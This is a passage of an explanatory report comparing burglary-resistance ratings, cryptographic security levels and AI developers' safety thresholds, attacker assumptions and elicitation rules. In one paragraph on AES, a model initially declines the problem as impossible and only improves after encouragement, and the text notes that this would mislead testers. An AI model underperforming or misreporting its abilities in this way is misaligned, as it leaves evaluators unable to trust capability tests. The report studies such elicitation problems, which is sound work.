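The committee has revised its methods for other reasons too. According to the standards site Genorma, a 2007 draft amendment changed the core-drilling test for strongrooms because trials had shown that the test did not reflect how criminals worked. The latest draft revision, *Secure storage units* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, keeps the original and T2 lists in separate annexes and adds a hydraulic-tool test with its own mark, HYD. DIN accepted public comments on the draft until 29 October 2026.

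### A toolkit and a delay

The British standard LPS 1175 covers products such as doors, shutters, fences and security cabinets. BRE Global publishes it and certifies products under the LPCB brand. Until 2019, each product received a single security rating from SR1 to SR8. The attack tools became more powerful with each rating. The required delay rose from one minute at SR1 to ten minutes at SR4, stayed at ten through SR7 and reached 20 at SR8.

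Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* gives two examples of buyers whom the old single scale served badly. A remote building at risk of petty theft may need five minutes of delay because help is far away, but it does not need to resist sledgehammers. A city jeweller's shop may face professionals with grinders, but need only two minutes of delay because the police are close. Under the old scale, the remote building's owner had to pay for more tool resistance than the site required, and the jeweller had to pay for a longer delay than the shop required.

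Issue 8 of the standard, which took effect in January 2019, separated the two. BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), a slightly corrected version, rates products with a letter from A to H for the toolkit and a number for the delay in minutes (1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20). The remote building could now have a B5 door and the jeweller a D3 shutter. The table gives examples of the tools, the limits on each attack and the old rating closest to a new one.

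| Toolkit | Examples of tools | Attackers | Tools per attacker | Old rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Knife, screwdriver, short lever | 1 | 2.5 kg | SR1 (A1) |
| B | Claw hammer, 3.6 V drill | 1 | 5 kg | SR2 (B3) |
| C | Axe, crowbar, gas torch, 12 V drill | 1 | 10 kg | SR3 (C5) |
| D | Sledgehammer, 12 V grinder | 1 | 20 kg | SR4 (D10) |
| E | 18 V grinder and circular saw | 1 | 25 kg | SR5 (E10) |
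| F | 36 V grinder, pickaxe | 2 | 25 kg | SR6 (F10) |
| G | 54 V grinder, petrol grinder and chainsaw | 2 | 25 kg | SR7 (G10) |
| H | Oxyacetylene cutter, larger petrol saws | 2 | 25 kg | SR8 (H20) |

Testers choose tools from the list before each attack and must stay within the weight limit. This limit reflects what a burglar can carry, so it serves part of the purpose of the basic value in EN 1143-1. Toolkits A to E also limit the number of each tool, including batteries and grinder discs, so testers cannot carry out an attack that would wear out a dozen discs. In this way LPS 1175 avoids one of the faults ESSA found in ratings based on minutes alone.

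The delay counts only the time a tool is in use, not rests, tool changes or inspections. A test for a five-minute rating can therefore last up to 20 minutes in total, and a test for a 20-minute rating can last an hour. The extra time gives the owner a margin, as it does for safes, but a long delay is useful only if somebody notices the attack early enough to respond.

BRE Global expects buyers to combine products. It considers two layers rated F5 a more likely way to get ten minutes of delay than a single layer rated F10. Adding the ratings seems reasonable if the burglar has to defeat each layer separately, but less so if the layers share a weakness, because a burglar who has learned to open the first F5 door may open an identical second one faster.

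Anterola and colleagues similarly recommended that AI thresholds fix the computing budget and test setup along with the ability. LPS 1175 goes further by including the setup in the rating, so anyone who quotes a door's C5 rating gives both the toolkit (C) and the minutes of resistance (five).

### Why the tool lists changed in 2019

Tools can go off the market as well as improve. Hilson, in *Security Perimeters*, names a 7.2 V drill as one of the listed tools that had become unavailable before the 2019 revision. A test with a tool that nobody can buy is hard to repeat and is weak evidence about current burglars.

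The larger change was the spread of powerful battery tools. According to its record of amendments, BRE Global replaced the mains-powered tools in the stronger toolkits with portable ones that run on batteries or petrol, and the hand drill in toolkit B with a small electric drill. It also added a second attacker for the three strongest toolkits and introduced the weight limit for all of them. A mains grinder may cut well, but a burglar at a perimeter fence would need a socket to use it. The revision therefore made the test more realistic rather than simply making every tool stronger.

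BRE Global had also misjudged how burglars use bigger tools. International Security Expo's *LPS 1175 Issue 8* (2021), which draws on an interview with BRE's Richard Flint, explains that the old scale paired bigger tools with longer attacks, whereas many attackers use a bigger tool to get in faster. The top three ratings were practically useless because they required products to withstand powerful tools for longer than manufacturers could realistically achieve. A product that resists a petrol grinder for three minutes can now get a G3 rating. The old scale had no rating between SR6 and SR7, which required ten minutes.

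An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that attackers with better tools also spend more time. Many would probably use the tools to save effort. A test that gives a large team several months and the most advanced methods would not measure what a small group could do with those methods in a weekend.

### Have cheap grinders outrun the certificates?

Thieves can now buy a professional-grade cordless cutting tool for under £200. Hilson argued in 2026 that the gap between what certificates assure and what real security demands had never been wider. Hilson is sales and marketing director of PFL Access Management, a perimeter security company, and so has a commercial interest in customers reconsidering their fences and gates.

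The evidence comes mainly from police reports. In Hampshire, thieves cut through a fence with an angle grinder and stole six small excavators. Avon and Somerset Police warn construction firms that the wider availability of cordless grinders is contributing to more attempted break-ins. These reports show that grinders threaten ordinary businesses, but they don't give the barriers' ratings, so they don't show that any certified product failed before its rated time.

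The complaint only partly applies to BRE Global's ratings, because toolkits D to G include cordless grinders of increasing power, from 12 V to 54 V. A gate rated E10 has withstood attacks with an 18 V grinder for ten minutes of working time, and the price of the grinder does not change that result. But toolkits A to C contain no grinder, so a C5 rating shows that a fence can resist an axe and a crowbar but gives a buyer no assurance against someone with a £200 grinder.

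Hilson's article is more favourable to LPS 1175 than its opening suggests. It says each toolkit reflects what criminals could obtain when the standard was published, but concludes that Issue 8 is still relevant. It is more critical of the European standard for doors and windows, because the fourth class still refers to a 14.4 V drill and the power tools in the two highest classes run on mains electricity. It advises buyers to find out which tools local intruders are likely to have and choose a rating to match.

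BRE Global's rough guidance for this choice is toolkits A and B for homes and low-risk businesses, C and D for ordinary commercial risks, E and F for high-security sites, and G and H for extremely high risks. This guidance has probably gone out of date faster than the toolkits, because grinders are now cheap. If ordinary thieves now bring 18 V grinders to building sites, a manager who follows the guidance and buys a C5 fence will have one that is correctly certified but too weak for the site. Revising the contents of toolkit E would not help, because the manager did not buy a fence rated against it.

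An AI threshold based on attacker effort could become outdated in the same way. Suppose a regulator sets the limit E at $25,000 because that is what a small criminal group can spend. If such groups can later spend $250,000, the threshold will no longer protect against them, even if testers still measure the least effort required accurately with current methods. Regular retesting accounts for better elicitation, but the regulator also has to review what attackers can spend to keep the limit current.

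### Reading a rating from an earlier issue

Payment-terminal approvals expire on a set date, but a new issue of LPS 1175 does not invalidate certificates for earlier issues. Manufacturers don't have to retest their products, according to International Security Expo. BRE regularly audits manufacturers to check that their products still perform as certified. An audit can confirm that a new fence is as strong as the sample the laboratory attacked years ago, but it cannot confirm that burglars still use the tools from that test.

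A buyer can therefore rely on an older certificate as long as the site still faces the threat that the earlier issue covered. To judge this, the buyer has to know which issue applies, and UK trade descriptions law requires manufacturers to declare it. This leaves more work to buyers than an expiry date would, but a homeowner doesn't have to replace a sound door just because thieves elsewhere have started using petrol saws.

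BRE Global's comparison of old and new ratings is helpful but approximate. For example, it matches SR6 to F10, which both stand for ten minutes of delay. But the old test had one attacker, who could use mains-powered tools, while the new test has two attackers with 36 V battery tools. The second attacker makes the new test harder, though the old mains tools may have been more powerful. An SR6-certified product would therefore not necessarily earn F10 today.

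## Encryption: effort measured against a reference problem

A burglary rating goes out of date because it is measured in minutes, and better tools make break-ins faster. Cryptographers instead count the steps in an attack. Faster computers complete each step sooner but don't change the number of steps. For newer algorithms, the US standards body also compares each attack with a standard task, so its ratings don't depend on a forecast of computer prices.

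### What a bit of security measures

An encryption key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a k-bit key has 2ᵏ possible values. If the best attack is to try every key, the attacker finds the right one after 2ᵏ⁻¹ attempts on average. An algorithm has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about as much work as trying 2ᵏ keys.

Turning bits into money requires an assumption about speed and price. A machine that tests v keys per second needs, on average,

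machine-years = 2ᵏ⁻¹ ÷ (v × 31.6 million)

where 31.6 million is the number of seconds in a year. Suppose, in round invented figures, that a machine tests a trillion keys per second and costs $10,000 a year to run. An 80-bit key takes 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³, attempts. That is 19,000 machine-years, at a cost of $190 million. An attacker who could afford 19,000 machines would finish in a year.

| Key length in bits | Machine-years | Cost |
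|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.001 (10 hours) | $11 |
| 80 | 19,000 | $190 million |
| 112 | 8 × 10¹³ | $8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 128 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | $5 × 10²² |

Designers can set an encryption scheme's safety margin directly by choosing the key length. The earlier formula for an AI threshold, log₂(e₀/E), measures the same margin in bits. Against an attacker with $25,000, an 80-bit key has a margin of about 13 bits, so it lasts about 26 years if computing costs halve every two years. A 112-bit key adds 32 bits of margin and lasts about 90 years. AI developers have no comparable way to add margin to a model.

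Some algorithms provide far fewer bits of security than there are bits in the key. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who factors the product can work out the private key. Factoring is much faster than trying every key, so a 2048-bit RSA key has only about 112 bits of security.

The measure covers little besides computing. It leaves out the expertise and equipment that smart-card evaluators score, and it assumes that the attacker already knows the best published method. It also doesn't account for flaws in products. EUCLEAK, for example, extracted keys with about 128 bits of security by measuring the chip, without solving the mathematical problem.

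### How cheaper hardware overtook DES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, with a fixed key length of 56 bits. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that a purpose-built machine costing about $20 million could find a key within a day. That was a plausible sum for an intelligence agency but not for most criminals. In 1993, Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in a few hours.

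In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke DES encryption by trying keys one after another. It tested about 90 billion keys per second, fast enough to try all 2⁵⁶ in nine days, and found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours after searching about a quarter of them. Six months later, the same machine and a network of volunteers' computers solved another challenge in 22 hours. In 2006, German researchers built a machine for about $10,000 that took roughly a week to find a key.

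None of these machines depended on a mathematical flaw in DES. Researchers had found theoretical shortcuts by then, but these needed so much encrypted data that trying every key was more practical. A full search still took 2⁵⁶ attempts in 2006, as it had in 1977. Only its price had changed, which makes DES a purer case of threshold drift than the broken chips and payment terminals.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was slow to act. In 1993 it had reapproved DES for another five years. In 1999 it restricted DES to older systems and told agencies to prefer Triple DES, which applies the algorithm three times. It did not withdraw the DES standard until 2005, seven years after the public demonstration.

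### Retirement dates for weak keys

NIST now publishes retirement dates for cryptographic algorithms years in advance. Its 2020 key-management guidance sets these dates by bits of security, so one date covers every algorithm of similar strength.

| Bits of security | Example | Last year for protecting new data |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1024-bit RSA | 2013 |
| 112 | 2048-bit RSA | 2030 |
| 128 | 3072-bit RSA, AES-128 | No date set |

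After the date, organisations may still use the old keys to read data they have already encrypted or to check old signatures. The old data may no longer be safe, because an attacker who copied it earlier can decrypt it once breaking the key becomes feasible. A designer therefore has to add the years a secret must last to the years the system will be in use. A file encrypted in 2029 that must stay secret for ten years needs a key that will hold until 2039.

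NIST can retire a single algorithm early. Three-key Triple DES has about 112 bits of security, but NIST ended its use for new encryption after 2023. Triple DES processes data in small blocks, so encrypting too much data with one key can leak information, however long the key is.

The dates have moved, as they did for payment terminals. NIST first planned to drop 80-bit strength after 2010, then allowed another three years for signatures while organisations caught up. In a draft of November 2024, it also proposed relaxing the 2030 deadline for 2048-bit RSA. Organisations could keep using these keys if they accepted the risk, but would have to give up RSA of every length after 2035, because a large quantum computer could break it. The proposal would save them from moving to longer RSA keys and then replacing RSA altogether a few years later. This is a better reason for delay than a late standard,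 though it still leaves weaker keys in use for longer.

Published dates work well when the effort needed to break a key falls gradually. Researchers track that effort by breaking ever larger test keys. Nadia Heninger, who took part in a record-setting break in 2020, told SciTechDaily that regular records are necessary for updating the recommended key sizes. But a new method can suddenly make a date obsolete. In late November 2026, people speculated that an AI company had found a far faster way to factor large numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). No such method has appeared, but if one did, the 2030 date would offer no protection.

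### Five categories for quantum-resistant algorithms

When NIST asked cryptographers in 2016 for algorithms that could withstand quantum computers, it had trouble setting a minimum strength in bits. Nobody knew how fast or expensive quantum computers would be, and researchers were still discovering algorithms for them. NIST instead defined strength by comparison with reference problems, which are standard tasks used to measure the difficulty of other tasks. To qualify for a category, an algorithm must require computing resources to break that are at least roughly equal to those needed to solve the category's reference problem.

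| Category | Reference problem | Algorithms NIST has standardised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find an AES-128 key | ML-KEM-512 |
| 2 | Find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest | ML-DSA-44 |
| 3 | Find an AES-192 key | ML-KEM-768, ML-DSA-65 |
| 4 | Find two inputs with the same SHA-384 digest | None from these two families |
| 5 | Find an AES-256 key | ML-KEM-1024, ML-DSA-87 |

AES is the encryption standard that replaced DES, and the number after its name is the key length. SHA-256 and SHA-384 condense a file into a short digest. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

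The advantage of a comparison is easy to see in symbols. If the best attack on algorithm X takes N_X steps, finding the AES key takes N_A steps, and a step costs p at date t, then

cost of breaking X ÷ cost of finding the AES key = (N_X × p) ÷ (N_A × p) = N_X ÷ N_A

The price of computing doesn't affect the comparison, because it changes the price of both attacks by the same factor. NIST estimates that finding an AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary logic operations. Suppose an attack on X takes 2¹⁴⁵, four times as many. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, so do both attacks, and X is still four times as hard to break. But if someone finds a method that breaks X in 2¹²⁰ operations, X immediately falls out of category 1, even though computers are no faster.

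Between its 2016 call for algorithms and another in 2022, NIST lowered its estimate of the quantum operations needed to find an AES-128 key by a factor of about 8,000, because researchers had designed more efficient quantum circuits for the search. It did not have to change the definition of category 1, because the definition specifies the task, not the number of operations.

The price of a step cancels out of the comparison only if both attacks use the same kind of step. Searching for an AES key takes a lot of processing but hardly any memory, whereas some attacks on the newer algorithms need enormous amounts of memory. If the price of memory fell faster than the price of processors, those attacks would become cheaper relative to the AES search even if nobody improved them. Quantum computers would change the ranking much more, because they would make RSA easy to break but help far less against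 AES. NIST therefore requires an algorithm to match its reference problem on every measure of attacker effort that matters in practice, including for attacks with quantum computers.

Attacks can also become easier while the ranking stays the same. If NIST's categories had existed in 1977 with "find a DES key" as a reference problem, an algorithm as strong as DES would have kept its place ever since, but by 2006 anyone with $10,000 could have broken both. The categories work because AES-128 starts with a huge security margin, and NIST would still have to retire category 1 if that margin ran out. An AI threshold pegged to a reference problem would likewise need a check that the problem is still hard enough.

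### HAWK: a new method for $100,000

In 2022, NIST asked for more signature algorithms that could resist quantum computers. One candidate was HAWK. Its designers included Leo Ducas and others at Leiden and at the Dutch research centre CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). After two years and two rounds of expert review, HAWK reached the third round.

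On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models, found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and published papers. Using the model cost about $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Humans mostly managed the project, for example by advising the model on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking.

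For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. If each step took as long as a key test on the trillion-per-second machine above, the attack would take a quarter of a second instead of seven months. Larger versions remain impractical to break because the work still grows exponentially with key size. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, and its compactness had been one of its main attractions. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

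HAWK shows how a reference problem helps reviewers assess a new attack method. Finding an AES key was as hard on 29 July as it had been a week earlier, so reviewers could see that HAWK now fell short of that benchmark without estimating what an attack would cost in dollars. No one had deployed HAWK, so no products had to be replaced. Anthropic had told the designers in June, which gave them time to check the result before it became public.

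The $100,000 paid for inventing the attack, a step that smart-card evaluators would score under identification. It excludes the researcher's salary and the cost of building the model. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that outsiders could not have bought the same result at that price in July, because Anthropic had not released the model. Even so, the sum is small compared with two years of review by specialists, and it replaced much of the expertise as well as the time.

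### Could the reference problem itself weaken?

Ratings based on a reference problem are meaningful only while that problem stays hard. If someone found a much faster way to recover AES-128 keys, weaker algorithms could qualify for category 1. NIST's choice of AES is reassuring because cryptographers have examined it more closely than almost any other algorithm since its adoption in 2001.

Anthropic also tried its model on AES. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its security margin. The model sped up the best existing attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, again for about $100,000. The attack is still far from practical because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, and it does not apply to the full ten rounds, so Category 1 is unchanged.

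In its first runs, the model made little attempt at the problem, reporting that AES was too well studied for an improvement to be possible. A researcher told it that models tend to give up too early, and it then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more short messages, which contained encouragement but no cryptography. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have wrongly recorded that the model could not find an improvement.

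Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the attack, which nobody can run in full. They could check the HAWK attack by running it on a small key. This matters in practice for a reference problem, because a standards body has to know whether a claimed improvement is real before it changes any rating.

### RSA-260 and RSA-896: an old method at a lower price

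In 1991, the company RSA published a list of test numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes for factoring them. The largest one factored was RSA-250, which has 250 digits, or 829 bits. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), factoring it took about 2,700 core-years, the work one processor core would do in 2,700 years.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the same general method and an optimised version of existing open-source software. The main change was to move the heavy calculations to graphics processors (GPUs). Cognition's AI agents helped write and speed up the code, tune its settings and organise the computation.

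Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896 (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) gives the time and computing used. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the computation ran on idle GPUs.

| | HAWK | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
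|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 60 hours | About two weeks | Ten days |
| Cost | $100,000 of model use | $414,000 of computing | About $900,000 at RSA-260 prices |
| Computing | Not the main expense of an attack | 13 GPU-years | 30 GPU-years |
| What AI did | Found a new method | Helped adapt and run known software | Adapted known software |
| What changed | Designers withdrew HAWK | A new record | A new record |

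The HAWK figure is the cost of inventing an attack, while the RSA figures are the cost of carrying out a known attack on a single number. Both RSA figures are market values for the computing. Lu used spare capacity, so the actual expense was lower. The RSA-896 estimate applies Lu's cost per GPU-day to Weis's longer computation.

Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing as RSA-250 (Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). Lu estimated that the new code did the most demanding stage with about a tenth of the computing that the best publicly known software had needed, a saving of about 3.3 bits. This complicates the claim that cheaper computing affects both sides of a comparison equally. Better factoring code reduces the effort needed to break RSA but doesn't help someone searching for an AES key,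 so RSA became slightly weaker relative to AES without any new mathematics.

The records do not threaten current RSA keys. *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit key at about 74 bits of security. A 2048-bit key has 112 bits, so it takes about 275 billion (2³⁸) times as much work to break. NIST had already stopped allowing even 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013, so it did not have to withdraw anything.

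Such progress has already made attacks on shorter keys affordable to almost anyone, as happened with DES, even though the keys themselves did not change. In 1999, when many websites used 512-bit RSA keys, a team of researchers needed about seven months to factor RSA-155, a number of that length. In 2026, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* factored the same number in about 700 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $2,500 at the price Lu used.

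### A faster method that is still too expensive

A new method can also be a warning long before it lowers any rating. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company found the attack using unreleased Claude models.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by reviewers who saw the results in advance, explains why the standards can stay in use. At today's key sizes, the new attack takes vastly more computing than the best earlier ones, which are themselves far from feasible. The least computing needed for any known attack is therefore unchanged, and so is each algorithm's position relative to AES. However, the computing the new attack needs grows much more slowly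 with key size than cryptographers had expected. Longer keys would add less protection against quantum computers than planned, and the reviewers expect others to improve the attack soon.

A category reflects only the easiest attack known today, so it cannot convey this kind of warning. CIRG's advice partly makes up for this by recommending the highest security level each application can support, and combinations of algorithms with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery doesn't break everything. CIRG also recommends systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, and more standards for organisations to choose from.

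CIRG still advises organisations to keep moving away from RSA, because a quantum computer could break current systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and the US National Security Agency have also called for a fast move.

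## What AI safety frameworks and rules say about attackers and elicitation

A cryptographer can state the effort of an attack as a number of operations. AI developers usually describe a type of attacker instead, such as a novice or a well-funded team, and seldom specify how much time or money that attacker would spend. Most of their policies are equally vague about how hard testers should try to elicit a dangerous capability.

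### Which attacker each threshold assumes

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Companies that publish their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have disclosed little about which attackers they consider, although they cannot withdraw a model if they have misjudged those attackers.

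The table compares four policies. The Anthropic entries come from its July 2026 text, and the others from the versions Zhang surveyed.

| Developer | Attacker assumed | Elicitation in tests | Allowance for later methods | What prompts a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Science graduates; for new weapons, a team with millions of dollars | No stated standard | No stated margin | A report every three to six months; a much more capable model |
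| OpenAI | Novices and experts | The high end of what attackers would do | Counts each result as a lower bound | A new frontier model; a major change in how people can use an old one |
| Google DeepMind | For weapons, people with low to medium resources | Suitable software and tools around the model | An alert level below the dangerous one | Regular tests, more often if progress speeds up |
| Microsoft | From low-skilled people to well-resourced experts | Extrapolated to the resources of the assumed attackers | Regular checks for better fine-tuning and tools | At least every six months |

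Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the most detail about weapons. A model crosses its first weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A model crosses the second threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The policy's example of such a team has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top universities.

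Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which the company covers separately in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Comparisons that still list a cyber entry under the policy, including one from January 2026, refer to an older version.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares thresholds at six companies and finds that almost all concern AI help for people, mostly those with little skill. The policies generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these could do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its critical level includes help for a well-resourced expert attacking well-defended targets.

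Two developers come close to pegging a threshold to an amount of effort. Magic, which builds coding models, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This description fixes expertise, time and money together. In its policy, Meta considers whether a model can find, for much less, software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. The expert month works like a cryptographer's reference problem, but it is less stable because experts with AI tools can find more in a month than they could before. Meta would therefore have to specify which tools the team has.

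Numbers like these are rare. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that industry thresholds typically lack a basis in specific threat models. The paper calls for quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. It proposes estimating risk with Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities for many linked factors. An estimate of attacker effort could be one of the inputs, because the effort an attack takes affects how many people could carry it out.

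### Help compared with what?

Most thresholds are based on how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, so the result depends on the tools the attacker already has. OpenAI compares a novice who has its model with one who has the tools available in 2021. For its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon considers whether its model helps beyond other publicly available research or tools, which improve every year.

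Amazon's moving comparison can make a threshold ineffective. Suppose five companies release equally dangerous models in the same month. Each can argue that its model adds no risk, because an attacker could use one of the other four. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Comparing models with the tools available in a fixed year avoids this problem, though testers will find it harder to recreate the tools of 2021 as time passes.

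A comparison that changes with the available tools is more useful for deciding how urgently to fix a weakness. Anthropic's draft severity scale for ways around its models' cyber safeguards measures what an attacker gains beyond the tools available on the day of the assessment, so a technique that unlocks nothing beyond what ordinary scanners can do scores zero. But a developer that applied the same rule to a capability threshold could drop its safeguards because other developers had none.

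### How hard testers have to try

METR lists the intention to fully elicit models' capabilities among the common elements of company policies. Anthropic's policy shows how hard it has been to turn that intention into a rule. The 2023 version set specifics such as using 1% of computing for elicitation and leaving a sixfold margin before the next dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the elicitation specifics with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential attackers, because it had found that specific methods go out of date. It also dropped the fixed margin because it could not confidently predict with its techniques how large the margin should be.

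The figures had not guaranteed good tests. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models as a result.

The current version of Anthropic's framework has no elicitation standard in its main text. Anthropic promises to publish its evaluations and explain its conclusions, but the old rule about matching attackers now appears only in the change log. That rule was vague, though an outside reviewer could at least have asked whether the testers had followed it.

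OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stronger on this point. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best software and tools available, to approximate the high end of what attackers would do. They adapt the method to the access people will have, for instance by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to publish. The framework also treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because elicitation keeps improving, but it doesn't estimate how far the model's true capability is likely to exceed that bound.

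Microsoft's policy comes closest to an effort score. If its testers use fewer resources than the attackers in a threat model could, they should extrapolate their results to the attackers' resources. Smart-card evaluators do something similar when they score an attack as needing five months of measurements after a much shorter test. Microsoft does not define how much money or time each kind of attacker has, so two teams could follow the rule and extrapolate to very different levels of resources.

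Even a simple choice, such as how many attempts to allow, depends on the attacker. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, five attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success and 100 attempts give 87%. Zhang asks which number better reflects an attacker's time and money, and most policies don't include the information needed to answer. An attacker who can check each result with little time or money would make 100 attempts, while one who has to test each result in a laboratory might manage only five.

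### What prompts a retest

A developer that expects elicitation to improve should retest old models as well as new ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would consider a full assessment of a new or existing model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar months because it had no metric for their effect. A regularly updated estimate of the least effort needed to obtain a capability would provide one. The developer could then retest whenever that effort had halved, however long that took.

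Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, and adds a separate analysis when it deploys one that is significantly more capable. Better elicitation of an existing model does not trigger a separate analysis, so the improvement may have to wait for the next regular report. That wait is at most six months, much shorter than the years between versions of the payment-terminal requirements.

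Microsoft also checks its models at least every six months, citing progress in fine-tuning and tools. This is the clearest answer to threshold drift among the four policies, although the first check is a set of benchmarks and only models that do well on them get a deeper assessment.

Retesting against a threshold is less informative if the threshold keeps changing. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July, and three of those revisions changed the wording of a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. By contrast, the minimum score for a payment terminal's keypad stayed the same from 2010 to at least 2022. Some of Anthropic's changes were probably improvements, and readers can follow them in its change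 log, but an outsider cannot compare results from before and after a change without checking what the threshold meant each time.

### What the EU and US states require

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have legal duties under the EU's AI Act, and they can show that they meet them by signing a Code of Practice. Under the Code, signatories have to use at least state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning, better tools and more computing at run time, and at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to each risk. They also have to leave a safety margin for possible under-elicitation and for improvements after the test.

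The Code does not list the attackers or quantify their abilities, so each company still decides both for itself. It covers retesting in more detail than the company policies do. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has good reason to think the safety case no longer holds, for example after the model gains new tools or evaluation methods improve substantially. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. METR (2025) has published a template for company frameworks based mainly on the Code, with sections on when to assess models and when they might reach higher risk tiers.

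The US state laws mostly require companies to publish a framework and leave its contents to them.

| Rules | Elicitation standard | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | State of the art, and at least equal to relevant attackers | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | None | A published framework that the company must follow |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | A published framework, from January 2027 |
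| Illinois, SB 315 | None | A published framework, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and does not specify which attacker a company should assume. The company must explain how it sets and assesses its thresholds and what would make it update its framework. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this requirement, with its own system of tiers for each risk.

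Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. A regulator can check invoices to see whether testers spent a promised $500,000 on elicitation, but would find it hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" elicitation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

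The Illinois audits may fill part of this gap. Illinois is the first state to require audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company did the elicitation it promised, but only if the company's framework includes specific commitments.

The provisions for updating definitions mainly concern which companies and models the rules cover. California's Department of Technology can recommend updated definitions, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The European Commission can itself change the training compute threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Neither provision requires anyone to review what an attacker can now do with a given budget.

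### Attacker tiers

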